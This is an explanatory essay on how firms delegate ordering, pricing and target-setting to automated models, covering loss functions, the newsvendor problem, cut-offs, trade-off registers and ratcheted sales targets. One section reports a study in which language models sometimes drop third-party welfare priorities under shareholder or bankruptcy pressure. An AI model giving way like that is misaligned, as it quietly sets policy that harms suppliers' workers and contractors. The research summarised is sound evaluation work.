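# Delegating business decisions to automated models without ongoing human scrutiny of their trade-offs

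## How a forecast becomes a business decision

Businesses have always had to estimate the future to buy stock, hire staff and set budgets. Many now leave the estimating to a model, a computer program that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict what will happen next. Some also let the prediction trigger the decision. A supermarket's software, for example, may predict tomorrow's bread sales and send the order to the bakery before anyone has read the prediction. This saves a great deal of work, but it also delegates the choice of how much unsold bread to risk in order to avoid empty shelves. A firm can run such a system for years without anyone reviewing that choice.

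The volume of forecasts pushes retailers to delegate decisions to automated models, because people cannot inspect every forecast. The chapter *Choice under uncertainty* in *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals* (Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, 2023) notes that a retailer may need daily forecasts for more than 20,000 products in hundreds or thousands of stores.

Software also manages people. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines "algorithmic management" as software that fully or partly automates tasks traditionally done by human managers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the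 definition is broad enough to include tools that only record working time. In the four European countries, only 35% reported tools that evaluate workers, for instance by setting their targets or sanctioning poor performance. A study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025) for Euronews, used a narrower measure and found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make.

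### Forecast, target, decision rule and action

A forecast is a model's estimate of what will happen. A target is a level of performance that a firm asks someone to reach and may judge them by. A decision rule, such as "order the forecast quantity", turns a forecast into an action. The action is what the firm then does, such as placing an order, changing a price or sending someone a warning.

The four can involve quite different numbers. In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a firm expects to sell 100,000 units. It sets its sales representatives a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and it orders 120,000 from its manufacturer in case demand is higher than expected. Each figure is appropriate for its purpose, and the firm could not use one in place of another.

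Firms still confuse forecasts with plans and goals. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, says businesses do this frequently. Kolassa and his co-authors see this confusion in the phrase "we need to hit the forecast" in *Why does forecasting fail?*, another chapter of their book. Dennie (2025), a company's finance chief, writes in *Forecasts vs Target Setting* that many firms treat forecasts and targets as equivalent. These are the impressions of experienced people, none of whom measured how common the error is.

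### One number in a grocery chain

In a hypothetical example, a grocery chain orders fresh bread for each store every day. Its demand model predicts that one store will sell 400 loaves on a Friday. The decision rule is to order the forecast quantity, so 400 loaves arrive. The sales department also uses the forecast as the store's sales target. A dashboard compares actual sales with the 400 and applies a tolerance band, which is how far sales may differ from the forecast before the firm questions or penalises someone. Here the band is 5%, or 20 loaves. The store sells 370, so the software sends the store manager a warning.

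Suppose that 400 is the middle of the likely range, so that demand is as likely to fall below it as above. The store cannot sell bread it does not have, so 400 is both the target and the most it can sell. It reaches the target only by emptying the shelf, which on a busy day means turning customers away. On quiet days it misses the target however well the manager runs it. If demand follows a bell curve around 400 with a standard deviation of 40 loaves, sales will fall below 380 on about 31% of days by chance alone. Managers are then warned for ordinary bad luck because the chain uses one number as a forecast, an order and a target, even though nobody chose this result and no part of the system has broken down.

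### Loss functions, proxies and overrides

The figure of 400 depends on a choice about how to weigh errors. Training adjusts a model until its errors on past data are small, and a formula called the loss function sets how much each kind of error counts. If the formula counts one loaf too many the same as one loaf too few, the prediction falls in the middle of the likely range. If it counts a missing loaf more heavily, the prediction rises and the chain throws away more bread. A programmer may have settled this trade-off between shortages and waste by accepting the default setting in a software package.

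The chain could instead leave the balance between empty shelves and waste out of the forecast and put it into the decision rule. It might set its order quantity to a quantile forecast, the level that demand will stay below with a stated probability, say 90%. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) argues for this separation. A retailer that has a forecast of the whole range of likely demand can simulate how different ordering policies would trade empty shelves against waste, and then pick one. A model that goes straight from sales records to an order quantity doesn't allow this comparison.

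*Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) points out, however, that when forecasting and ordering are separate steps, a good score on the forecast's loss function does not guarantee good orders. For example, forecasts for the same day can fluctuate as new data arrive, and ordinary accuracy scores may not reflect this. In a simulation of 10,000 periods in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), a seller who had to order in advance earned more with steadier forecasts under two of three ordering strategies. Someone therefore has to look at the orders as well as the forecast.

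Models also depend on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the firm cares about. The grocery chain wants to know how much bread people would buy, but its tills record only how much they did buy. If 450 customers want a loaf and the store has 400, the record shows 400. *Improving Retail Replenishment with Advanced Demand Forecasting Tools*, a blog post by the software vendor Increff, describes this as a routine problem, in which lost sales never reach the forecast unless someone flags them. A model trained on these records will tend to underestimate demand for products that sell out. The dashboard uses a different proxy, treating a shortfall in sales as a sign of poor management.

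An override is a person's decision to depart from what the model recommends. A store manager who knows about Friday's street festival might raise the order from 400 to 500. According to *Why does forecasting fail?*, people adjust most statistical forecasts before using them, sometimes because they have knowledge the model lacks and sometimes because they see patterns that are not there. An override changes one order but leaves the loss function, the target and the tolerance band unchanged, and the same model will produce Saturday's number.

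### Degrees of delegation

A firm can hand over a decision to different degrees. The model may recommend ordering 400 loaves and leave the manager to place the order. It may send the order automatically at six o'clock unless the manager has changed it. Or it may place the order without any review, so that the manager learns of it only when the bread is delivered.

Researchers have drawn up finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, from software that only assists to software that leaves the human "out of the loop". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort systems by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver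 or observer. They write mainly about language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to take actions over many steps, such as ordering stock or scheduling staff. Their main argument is that how far a system acts by itself is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. This applies to a simple bread forecast too, so a firm with an excellent model can still require human approval before the system acts.

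The Liquor Control Board of Ontario, a government-owned Canadian retailer, used a model to advise its store managers. Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023), in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, studied its 634 stores from 2011 to 2013. Headquarters forecast demand and sent each store "Suggested Order Quantities", but the managers decided what to order, and part of their pay depended on their store's sales. Their ordering varied widely, and differences between the stores explained less than half of the variation. Aguirregabiria and Guiton then simulated headquarters taking over the ordering. Storage and ordering costs fell by 23% on average, but annual profit rose by only 2%. Most of the gain was lost because headquarters relied on week-old sales data, while managers could see their own shelves. Choosing how much to delegate therefore also involves a trade-off, in this case between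 consistency and local knowledge.

Many systems automate some decisions and leave others to people. According to *Replenishment & Allocation*, SymphonyAI's description of its own product, the software sends out orders automatically if they pass set checks and refers riskier ones to a person. Whoever sets the checks therefore decides which orders a person sees. In British finance, full automation was still rare in 2024. In a survey that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published by the Bank as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and full automation in 2%, according to Global Relay's summary, *Three out of four UK financial services firms now using AI*.

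The degree of delegation in practice may differ from the degree on paper. The average store in the Ontario study carried about 2,000 products, too many for a manager to weigh each suggested order. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes managers likely to approve the suggestions anyway, so a model that officially advises comes close to acting alone. People also check less as they get used to a system. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. This may be reasonable where the tool has proved reliable, but it means a firm cannot tell from the original design how much it delegates now.

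### How scrutiny lapses

Ongoing scrutiny here means that someone regularly reviews the model's trade-offs and can change them. The grocery chain could send out all its bread orders without human approval and still review each quarter whether it is wasting too much bread or turning away too many customers. A manager who approves every order by hand but never considers that question is not providing this scrutiny. Tracking accuracy is not enough either, because a forecast can stay accurate while the chosen balance between waste and shortages goes out of date.

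Scrutiny can end without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose the planner who built the bread forecast gave waste and shortage equal weight because customers who found no bread usually bought rolls, so a missed sale cost the chain little. Two years later the chain stops selling rolls. The forecast is as accurate as before and triggers no alert, but customers who find the shelf empty now go to a competitor. Meanwhile, the sales department has started using the forecast to set each store's target. Human resources later connects the dashboard to the warnings, and a forecast built for planning becomes a measure of staff. By then the planner has moved to another job. Each step made sense to the person who took it, but an outdated judgement about the cost of a missed sale now helps determine which managers get into trouble.

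In most retail organisations, one team owns the forecast and several others use it, according to *A Simulation Environment and Reinforcement Learning Method for Waste Reduction* (2022). In *Sales and operations planning*, Kolassa and his co-authors describe the standard monthly planning process, in which the departments agree on one forecast. Sales then uses it to set targets, and operations uses it to plan stock and production. They add that sales managers who know this have a motive to push the forecast down, because a lower forecast makes their targets easier to reach.

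Van Hove (2023) observes in *The Limitations of Forecasts and Plans on Decision Making* that a forecaster makes a real decision when choosing between methods, but that once the chosen method runs periodically, it becomes an operating procedure and "stops being a decision". Van Hove, who works for a company that helps firms automate such decisions, does not present this as a danger. But the trade-off in the procedure still takes effect every day, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a choice.

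In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which treats the use of a model beyond its intended purpose as a source of additional risk. Under the guidance, even a sound and accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. Its point about misuse also applies to the bread forecast, which was sound as a forecast.

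A firm that delegates in this way needs to understand why unexamined trade-offs lead to decisions that nobody expected, and how people can stay answerable for those decisions. In the OECD survey, the most common concern among managers whose firms used algorithmic management was that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, which 28% raised. In the British finance survey, 84% of firms had made named individuals responsible for their AI, according to JD Supra's *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*. These were most often executives, though many firms also named developers or the business staff who used the system. Naming someone is only a start, because a decision owner must also answer for what a model's decisions cause and have the power to change or stop it. The grocery chain has no such person for the bread.

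## Finding the trade-offs inside a model before it is used

Whoever built the grocery chain's bread forecast chose the balance between waste and empty shelves before the chain used it to order any bread. A firm can find choices like this before it uses a model by examining the loss function, the proxy that the model predicts, the period over which the firm counts results, the constraints on the output, the cut-off at which a prediction leads to action, and the costs that nobody entered. This usually takes some arithmetic and a question to the person who built or sold the model, and rarely requires reading code.

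### What a loss function makes a model predict

Tomorrow's demand could take many values, and a model that gives a single number has to summarise them. The loss function determines which summary it gives. Suppose a café sold 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26 cakes on five days, the last because of a party, and wants one figure to plan with. Training looks for the figure with the smallest total loss over those days, and that figure depends on how the loss function counts a miss.

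| Loss function | How it counts a miss | What a model then predicts | Best figure for the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The miss multiplied by itself | The mean | 8 |
| Absolute error | The miss itself | The median | 4 |
| Quantile loss | The miss times a weight, here 3 for a missing cake and 1 for a leftover | A quantile, here 75% | 5 |
| Absolute percentage error | The miss divided by actual sales | A figure below the median | 3 |

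Under squared error, a miss of 20 cakes counts 400 times as much as a miss of one, so the forecast moves towards sales on the day of the party and settles on the mean. Under absolute error, raising the forecast by one cake reduces the error by one for every day with higher sales and increases it by one for every day with lower sales. Raising it therefore reduces the total error until half the days lie on each side, which is the median. The median would be the same even if the party had bought 260 cakes.

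Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, works the same way but with unequal weights. If each missing unit has weight *a* and each leftover unit has weight *b*, the best forecast is the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile. With weights of 3 and 1, this is the 75th percentile.

A firm can badly misjudge forecasts if it scores them with a measure that does not match the quantity it asked for. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three imaginary forecasters. One knew exactly how the price behaved and always gave the true mean. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, averaging 0.96 against 0.97, and a much lower percentage error. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to be told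 in advance how they will be scored, or else asked for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile.

Businesses have tended to favour percentage error. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it, and 10% or fewer used squared error. *Error measures*, a chapter of the textbook by Kolassa and his co-authors, uses a die to show how percentage error favours low forecasts. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an average percentage error of 71%. Forecasting 2 every time lowers it to 52%, because dividing by the actual roll magnifies the errors on low rolls. A retailer that picks its demand model by this measure will tend to get one that underestimates demand.

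Absolute error is a poor measure for products that sell slowly. If a shop sells a product on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, so the best forecast by this measure is also zero. A chain that ordered the forecast quantity would never stock the product.

*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) describes one pattern of demand for which the best forecast is 2, 1.68 or 0.69 units, depending on whether the firm uses squared, absolute or percentage error. Under absolute or percentage error, the best forecasts for individual products also tend not to add up to the best forecast for their total. For two unrelated products with this pattern, the best forecasts by percentage error are 0.69 each but 2.67 for the pair. Stores that order product by product and a warehouse that plans from the total would then use conflicting forecasts, although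 both used the same error measure.

Some evidence indicates that the choice of measure matters less than these examples suggest. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies between measures. But that study mainly examined how measures rank forecasting methods. Two measures can agree on the better method and still favor different forecasts from it, which changes the quantity the firm orders.

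The person who built the model should be able to say whether they would rather its forecast be too high or too low, and how strongly. If they cannot, the model is probably using a software default.

### The newsvendor problem

To set the weights in a quantile loss, a firm has to know what each kind of error costs. The standard way to work this out is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. It suits any product, such as bread, that a firm orders once and that soon loses its value.

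Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit short costs the firm 2 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 3. The firm is about to order *q* units and considers adding one more. If demand exceeds *q*, the extra unit sells and saves the firm 2. If not, it goes to waste and costs 3. Writing *F*(*q*) for the probability that demand is no higher than *q*, the extra unit is worth ordering as long as

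2 × (1 − *F*(*q*)) > 3 × *F*(*q*).

The two sides are equal when *F*(*q*) = 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The best order is therefore 95 units, the 40% quantile of demand, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean.

A firm that simply orders the mean forecast of 100 has also chosen a quantile, because the mean of a bell curve is its 50% quantile. That order is best only if a unit short costs the same as a unit left over, so the firm is acting as if the two costs were equal, whether or not anyone believes they are. Here the mistake raises the average cost only slightly, from 38.6 to 39.9 a day.

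Leaving out a cost can do much more damage. Suppose some customers who find the shelf empty do not come back, and the lost goodwill costs the firm another 4 for each unit short. Each unit short now costs 6, so the best order is the 6/(6 + 3), or 67%, quantile of demand, which is about 109. If the firm keeps ordering 95, its true cost averages 81.7 a day, compared with 65.5 at the better order.

The firm's reports would not show this if they cover only lost profit and waste. The recorded cost is 38.6 a day for an order of 95 and about 47.8 for an order of 109, so a manager who judged the model by those figures would reject 109, the better order. Intuition may not help either, since people facing this problem in experiments tend to order too close to average demand.

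The same arithmetic can be run backwards to inspect a model that someone else has set up. A firm that orders the 90% quantile behaves as if one unit short were as bad as nine left over, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. At the 95% quantile the ratio is 19, and at 99% it is 99. Many people would find a 99% service level reasonable but think it absurd to treat one missing loaf as being as bad as 99 wasted ones, even though these are the same policy. A ratio like this is an implied exchange rate, meaning how much of one good the firm gives up for a unit of another.

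### Proxies and time horizons

It helps to ask how a proxy could improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. For example, a call centre wants to solve customers' problems but trains its routing model to predict short calls, because the phone system records their length. When an adviser gives a hasty answer, the call is short, but the customer calls again the next day. Unless someone links the two calls, the model will send more customers to that adviser. The firm then solves fewer problems in exchange for shorter calls, though nobody decided how much of one to give up for the other.

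A model's time horizon determines how it trades short-term results against long-term ones. Suppose a streaming service has 10,000 customers who pay £10 a month, and its pricing model evaluates a rise to £11. At the higher price, an extra 2% of the remaining customers leave each month, starting with the first. Over three months the rise brings in about £317,000 instead of £300,000, so a model that counts only one quarter's revenue recommends it, even if it predicts perfectly how many customers will leave. By the ninth month, total revenue is lower than it would have been at £10, and over a year the service collects £1.16 million instead of £1.2 million.

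The reviewer therefore needs to know how far into the future the model's calculations extend, and what is likely to happen after that. This horizon often matches a reporting period or the length of the available data, and has little to do with how long the decision's effects last.

### Constraints and cut-offs

Firms often limit what a model may do, for example by capping a price or requiring a minimum level of service. Such a limit also sets an exchange rate between outcomes, even though it looks like a safeguard outside the trade-off. In the newsvendor example without goodwill, suppose a director requires that the firm meet all demand on 95% of days. The order rises from 95 to 133. Average shortages fall from about 11 units a day to less than 1, and average leftovers rise from about 6 to 33. Each shortage avoided adds 2.7 leftover units on average, but avoiding the last ones adds 19 each.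 If each leftover unit costs 3, the rule makes sense only if a shortage costs 57, but the firm had put that cost at 2.

One of the two figures must be wrong, and the director may well know something about customers that is not reflected in the figure of 2. The reviewer can start the discussion by asking what the firm would gain by moving the limit one step and who set it.

Constraints can also make a forecast irrelevant. *Error measures* points out that two forecasts of different accuracy may lead to the same production plan if logistics allow only one. If a bakery delivers only in trays of 50, forecasts of 90 and 110 may both produce an order of 100, and the tray size then affects waste more than the model does.

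When a model predicts a probability, the firm must choose a cut-off above which to act. If a missed case costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds *A*/(*A* + *M*), so a cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the two errors cost the same. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, 0.5 is the library's default for yes-or-no predictions and is "most likely not optimal" for a given task. In another scikit-learn example, tuning the cut-off to an insurance company's own measure of value lowered it to about 0.02. By the formula, that cut-off implies that a missed case costs about 49 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio is rough, because an insurer's costs may differ from one customer to the next.

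The formula also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an online course text, notes that a model's scores may be too high or too low, in which case a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance. It recommends choosing the cut-off using data that the model did not train on. It is simpler to ask a manager about the business side of the choice, which is how many false alarms would be acceptable to catch one more real case.

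### What the calculation leaves out

A model treats any cost missing from its calculation as zero. Lost goodwill was one such cost, and it is typical because the people who bore it left no record in the firm's data. A reviewer can look for others by asking who is affected by the decision but missing from the data. Store staff and the people who handle complaints often know. For the bread order, they might mention the baker who starts work at three in the morning when a large order arrives late, or the food bank that depends on the leftovers.

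Some omissions have technical causes. *Error measures* describes forecasting software that skips every period with no demand when it calculates percentage error, because it can't divide by zero. A forecast of 1,000 units for a product that nobody bought then affects the score no more than a forecast of 100, even though the firm still has to pay for the 1,000 units.

### Whether to build costs into training

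*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that a firm can get worse decisions from a model if it builds the relative importance of different errors into the loss function used for training. The main case was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a missed case may lead to a death and a false alarm is an inconvenience. The researchers assumed that errors on pneumonia cases matter 99 times as much as errors on any other class. They compared a model trained with those weights to one trained with an ordinary loss function, whose probabilities they adjusted afterwards using the weights.

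The data were 91,324 X-rays, each with one automatically generated label, which is a proxy for a confirmed diagnosis. Only about 0.3% of the training images had the pneumonia label. Autor and colleagues trained the network five times in each way and tested it on images it had not seen. They scored both versions by the weighted loss, which the first version had been trained to minimize. The first version's loss averaged 0.805. The version that ignored the weights until after training averaged 0.749, about 7% lower, and had a lower loss in every run. It also did better on the value of the final diagnoses, with 0.309 against 0.292.

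Their explanation is that a model in training learns to tell cases apart and also chooses what to output given what it has learned. The weights correct the choice but can weaken the learning. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two classes and the true chance of pneumonia in an X-ray is 10%. With 99-to-1 weights, the best output is 99 × 0.1/(99 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 92%. If the true chance is 90%, the best output is 99.9%. The best outputs for these two very different patients are close together, so learning to distinguish them improves the training score very little. In the extreme case where only pneumonia cases count, a model can score perfectly by reporting pneumonia for everyone.

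The remedy is to train the model to give accurate probabilities and then apply the costs in the decision rule. The second step is necessary, because when the researchers left the ordinary model's probabilities unadjusted, it did worse on the weighted loss than the model trained with weights. This approach also lets a manager change the costs without retraining the model.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary business models. The other tests in the study pointed the same way, but for two other lung and heart conditions the final diagnoses were no better on average. In a test on everyday photographs, the weighted loss fell by 27% while the value of the final classifications barely rose, from 0.988 to 0.989. Earlier work by three of the same researchers on a two-class version of the pneumonia task found only small effects. Under the theory, weighting can also strengthen learning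 in some cases. None of the tests involved forecasts of quantities such as demand. A firm can find out what works for its own model by training it both ways and comparing the results on the costs it cares about.

### Priorities that come with a bought-in language model

A firm that buys a language model for advice on decisions cannot inspect the loss function or ask who set the weights. The vendor has trained the model towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment, and those values also affect its business advice. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) measured how much choice this leaves the buyer. The title refers to the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce after alignment.

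Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is within the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it (option A) or halt production to find the source (option B). Option B was always the one that a vendor's stated values would favour. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in a neutral version, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: demands from shareholders, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen option A. Park counted a reversal when a model chose B at least half the time in the neutral version but less than half the time under pressure.

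| Model | Dilemmas where B led in the neutral version | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, such as suppliers' workers, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Claude's only reversal was on whether to give long-term contractors employee status when the firm was close to bankruptcy. Choosing a vendor can therefore decide part of a firm's policy towards its contractors, and the people making the choice are unlikely to realise this.

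In a second study, the two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After alignment, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings were about as lopsided as before, so alignment had changed the model's priorities without making it neutral.

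A firm may want a rigid model, since few would prefer an adviser that drops a food safety concern when shareholders complain. The unaligned Llama was less flexible than the results suggest. In the dilemmas where it leaned towards B, it chose B only 58% of the time on average, so chance or a small shift could reverse its choice. Because B was always the cautious option, a habit of answering B regardless of content would have looked like caution. Each kind of pressure was only a sentence or two long, and a firm that explained its reasons in detail might sway the models more. The models tested were small and have since been surpassed, so the percentages do not describe those a firm would buy today.

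The method should remain useful after the specific numbers are out of date. A firm can write 20 dilemmas from its own business, run each one many times with the options in both orders, and see which option the model favors when given no priorities. It can then state its actual priorities and check whether the answers change. Park recommends such tests before a firm delegates any authority, and again whenever the vendor updates the model. They matter more when a language-model agent acts on its own, for example by running a shop, because its leanings then directly affect orders and prices.

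Park also suggests, but does not test, that firms may hand their most contested decisions to a model to avoid an internal argument. If so, the trade-offs that most need discussion are the ones firms are most likely to delegate without it.

### A written list of trade-offs

What the reviewer finds should go into a written list that a manager can read without technical help. The firm can draw it up in five steps:

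1. Go through the loss function, proxy, time horizon, constraints, cut-offs and omissions, and write one line for each trade-off.
2. Work out the implied exchange rate. If the model uses a quantile or a cut-off, the formulas above give it directly. If not, run the model on last year's data, change one setting slightly, and count what the firm gains and what it gives up.
3. Put the rate in everyday terms, such as "we throw away two loaves to avoid turning away one customer", and take it to someone with the authority to accept or change it.
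4. Record that person's name and reasons, and the date.
5. Set the next review date, and note any event that should bring it forward.

The second step works even when the model is a black box. In the newsvendor example, raising the order from 95 to 96 adds about 0.4 leftover units a day and prevents about 0.6 shortages, so the firm accepts about two thirds of a leftover unit for each shortage it avoids. *Error measures* also recommends simulating how forecasts turn into decisions.

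The grocery chain's list might begin with the invented entries below. A real list would give names as well as job titles.

| Trade-off | Setting | Implied exchange rate | Approved by | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste against empty shelves | Order the 67% quantile | Two leftover loaves for one missing loaf | Head of bakery | March, or when the range changes |
| Fraud against delay in online orders | Hold an order if the chance of fraud exceeds 2% | 49 honest customers delayed for one fraud caught | Head of payments | April, or if fraud losses double |
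| Revenue now against customers kept | Judge price changes over 12 months | Revenue after a year counts for nothing | Finance director | June |
| Waste against food safety | Never sell bread past its use-by date | No exchange allowed; costs six loaves per store per day | Head of food safety | Yearly, or when the law changes |

A written reason would have helped with the bread forecast, because the decision to stop selling rolls would have been a clear signal to review the forecast. The firm can also check the list before launch, because a line without a name means that nobody has accepted that trade-off.

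### Values that nobody can price

The exchange rates in the table describe trade-offs the firm is already making. A chain that orders the 67% quantile treats one missing loaf as being as bad as two leftover loaves, whether or not anyone has written that down. Many people will object to the table on the grounds that dignity, safety or a customer's trust has no price. They are right that a rate doesn't measure what something is worth, but they can object to a rate they find offensive only after seeing it.

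Even if a firm is unsure of a value, entering a rough estimate that a named person is responsible for is much better than leaving it at zero by default. Suppose the newsvendor firm knows only that goodwill is worth between 2 and 6 for each unit short. The best order is then between 104 and 112. If the firm assumes 4 and orders 109, its average cost is at most about 3% above the lowest possible, whatever the true figure in that range. If it enters nothing, goodwill counts as zero and the firm orders 95. It then pays about 25% more than it needs to when the true figure is 4.

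Some values belong in the list as limits, like the use-by date in the table. A limit doesn't give safety a monetary value, but keeping to it still costs money, and recording that cost lets people see what they are committing to and defend it when budgets are tight. Limits can also conflict. A firm that promises never to sell old bread and never to run out of fresh bread will have to break one promise on some days, and it should decide beforehand which one.

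The objection is strongest when the people harmed by a trade-off are not the ones who approve the rate. The head of payments can accept 49 delayed customers for each fraud caught, but the customers have not agreed to it, and a single ratio doesn't show whether the delays always fall on the same people. The firm should therefore record in the entry who is harmed, and consult some of them before it approves the rate. If no rate or limit seems defensible to the people involved, as may happen with dismissals, the firm should leave the decision to a person who can hear each case.

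## Setting targets from a forecast

A firm makes further trade-offs when it turns a forecast into a target, because a target changes how people work. It has to choose which quantile of the forecast to use, whether to fix the target or let it move with results, how much to tell staff about the rule that sets it, and who may adjust it. A firm whose dashboard copies the forecast into the target column makes all four choices by default.

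### Which quantile becomes the target

If the forecast is right, the target's quantile determines how often people meet it. At the 90% quantile, they will succeed about one time in ten. The quantile also affects how much a bonus motivates them. Suppose a salesperson's weekly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and extra effort would add two sales.

| Target | Chance of meeting it with usual effort | Chance with extra effort |
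|---|---|---|
| 87 (10% quantile) | 90% | 93% |
| 100 (50% quantile) | 50% | 58% |
| 113 (90% quantile) | 10% | 14% |
| 123 (99% quantile) | 1% | 1.7% |

Extra effort raises a salesperson's chance of meeting a target most when the target is near the middle of the forecast. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* (Artz, Böke and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in the daily sales of 511 employees in 43 shops of a European clothing retailer. Staff earned a bonus of about 10% if they met a monthly sales target. Late in the month, they sold more if the target was still within reach, defined as a 10% to 90% chance of meeting it. The researchers used the weather to separate cause from effect, because rain sends shoppers indoors and a wet fortnight can bring an unreachable target back within reach without any effort by the staff.

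The target's effect on sales roughly doubled between 30% and 60% of the way through the month, and doubled again by 90%. Over the same period, the share of targets still within reach fell from 65% to 23%. A well-chosen monthly target therefore motivates most people weakly at first, and by the end it strongly motivates only the few who can still reach it.

The clothing staff met 43% of their targets, so the retailer was in effect setting targets at about the 57th percentile of their results. A budget based on those targets would have been too optimistic in most months. Staff who repeatedly missed their targets were also more likely to resign. That may suit a retailer that does not dismiss people for low sales, but not a firm that struggles to hire. *Target Setting* (Thomas, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 900 executives and managers in which targets tended to be easier when staff had good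 job prospects elsewhere. Easier targets can also suit creative work and jobs with several competing duties.

### Whether the target moves with results

A target that follows recent results stays realistic when demand changes. It also gives people a reason to hold back, because a good month now means a harder target later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Some of the best field evidence comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, where most of a salesperson's pay depends on performance. In about half of its sales units, supervisors set the monthly goals as they saw fit until August 2016. Some raised a person's goal sharply after good sales and others hardly did. CCU then moved these units to a public formula that already applied elsewhere in the company:

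goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, compared salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted to different degrees. Sales rose by an average of 19% for each standard deviation decrease in ratcheting. They estimate that removing ratcheting completely would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because no firm can credibly promise to ignore past results. Going from no ratcheting to some had twice the effect of going from an average to a high level, so even mild ratcheting can be costly.

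Under the formula, higher sales still lead to higher goals. Its weights add up to 1, so each extra case of beer sold today adds a full case to later goals, including a quarter of a case next month and half a case a year from now. After the change, daily sales were 8% lower once a salesperson had reached 80% to 90% of the monthly goal, and 18% lower just after they had passed it. One salesperson, quoted in a union document, said, "I just meet the goals." Commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal, which may explain part of the slowdown just past the goal but is less likely to explain the one at 80%.

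Expectations about future goals can reverse how salespeople respond to a current one. *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* (Brahm and Poblete) describes an earlier experiment at the same company, which raised or lowered the wine and spirits goals of 53 salespeople by 15% for two months. A lower wine goal makes each bottle of wine count for more in a salesperson's pay. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet, meaning raise later goals after strong sales, responded by selling more wine relative to spirits. Those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly sold less wine relative to spirits, apparently to keep the next goal low. The two reactions cancelled out, so a manager who looked only at the average would have concluded that goals made no difference.

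In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos found that retail store managers with good sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Managers who did this were more likely to beat the next year's target.

The effect is not universal. LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting* summarises a survey of 666 business entities in which firms often lowered strong managers' earnings targets after a miss and were reluctant to raise them after a success. Firms did the opposite with weak managers. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that firms raised senior managers' targets after good results, yet the managers then found their targets easier to meet. This pattern was stronger where the firm's long-term commitments were credible. The effect therefore depends on whether the target rises faster than people's ability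 to meet it, and whether they trust the firm not to exploit a good year. When a model resets targets every week, people have no such assurance unless someone limits what it may do.

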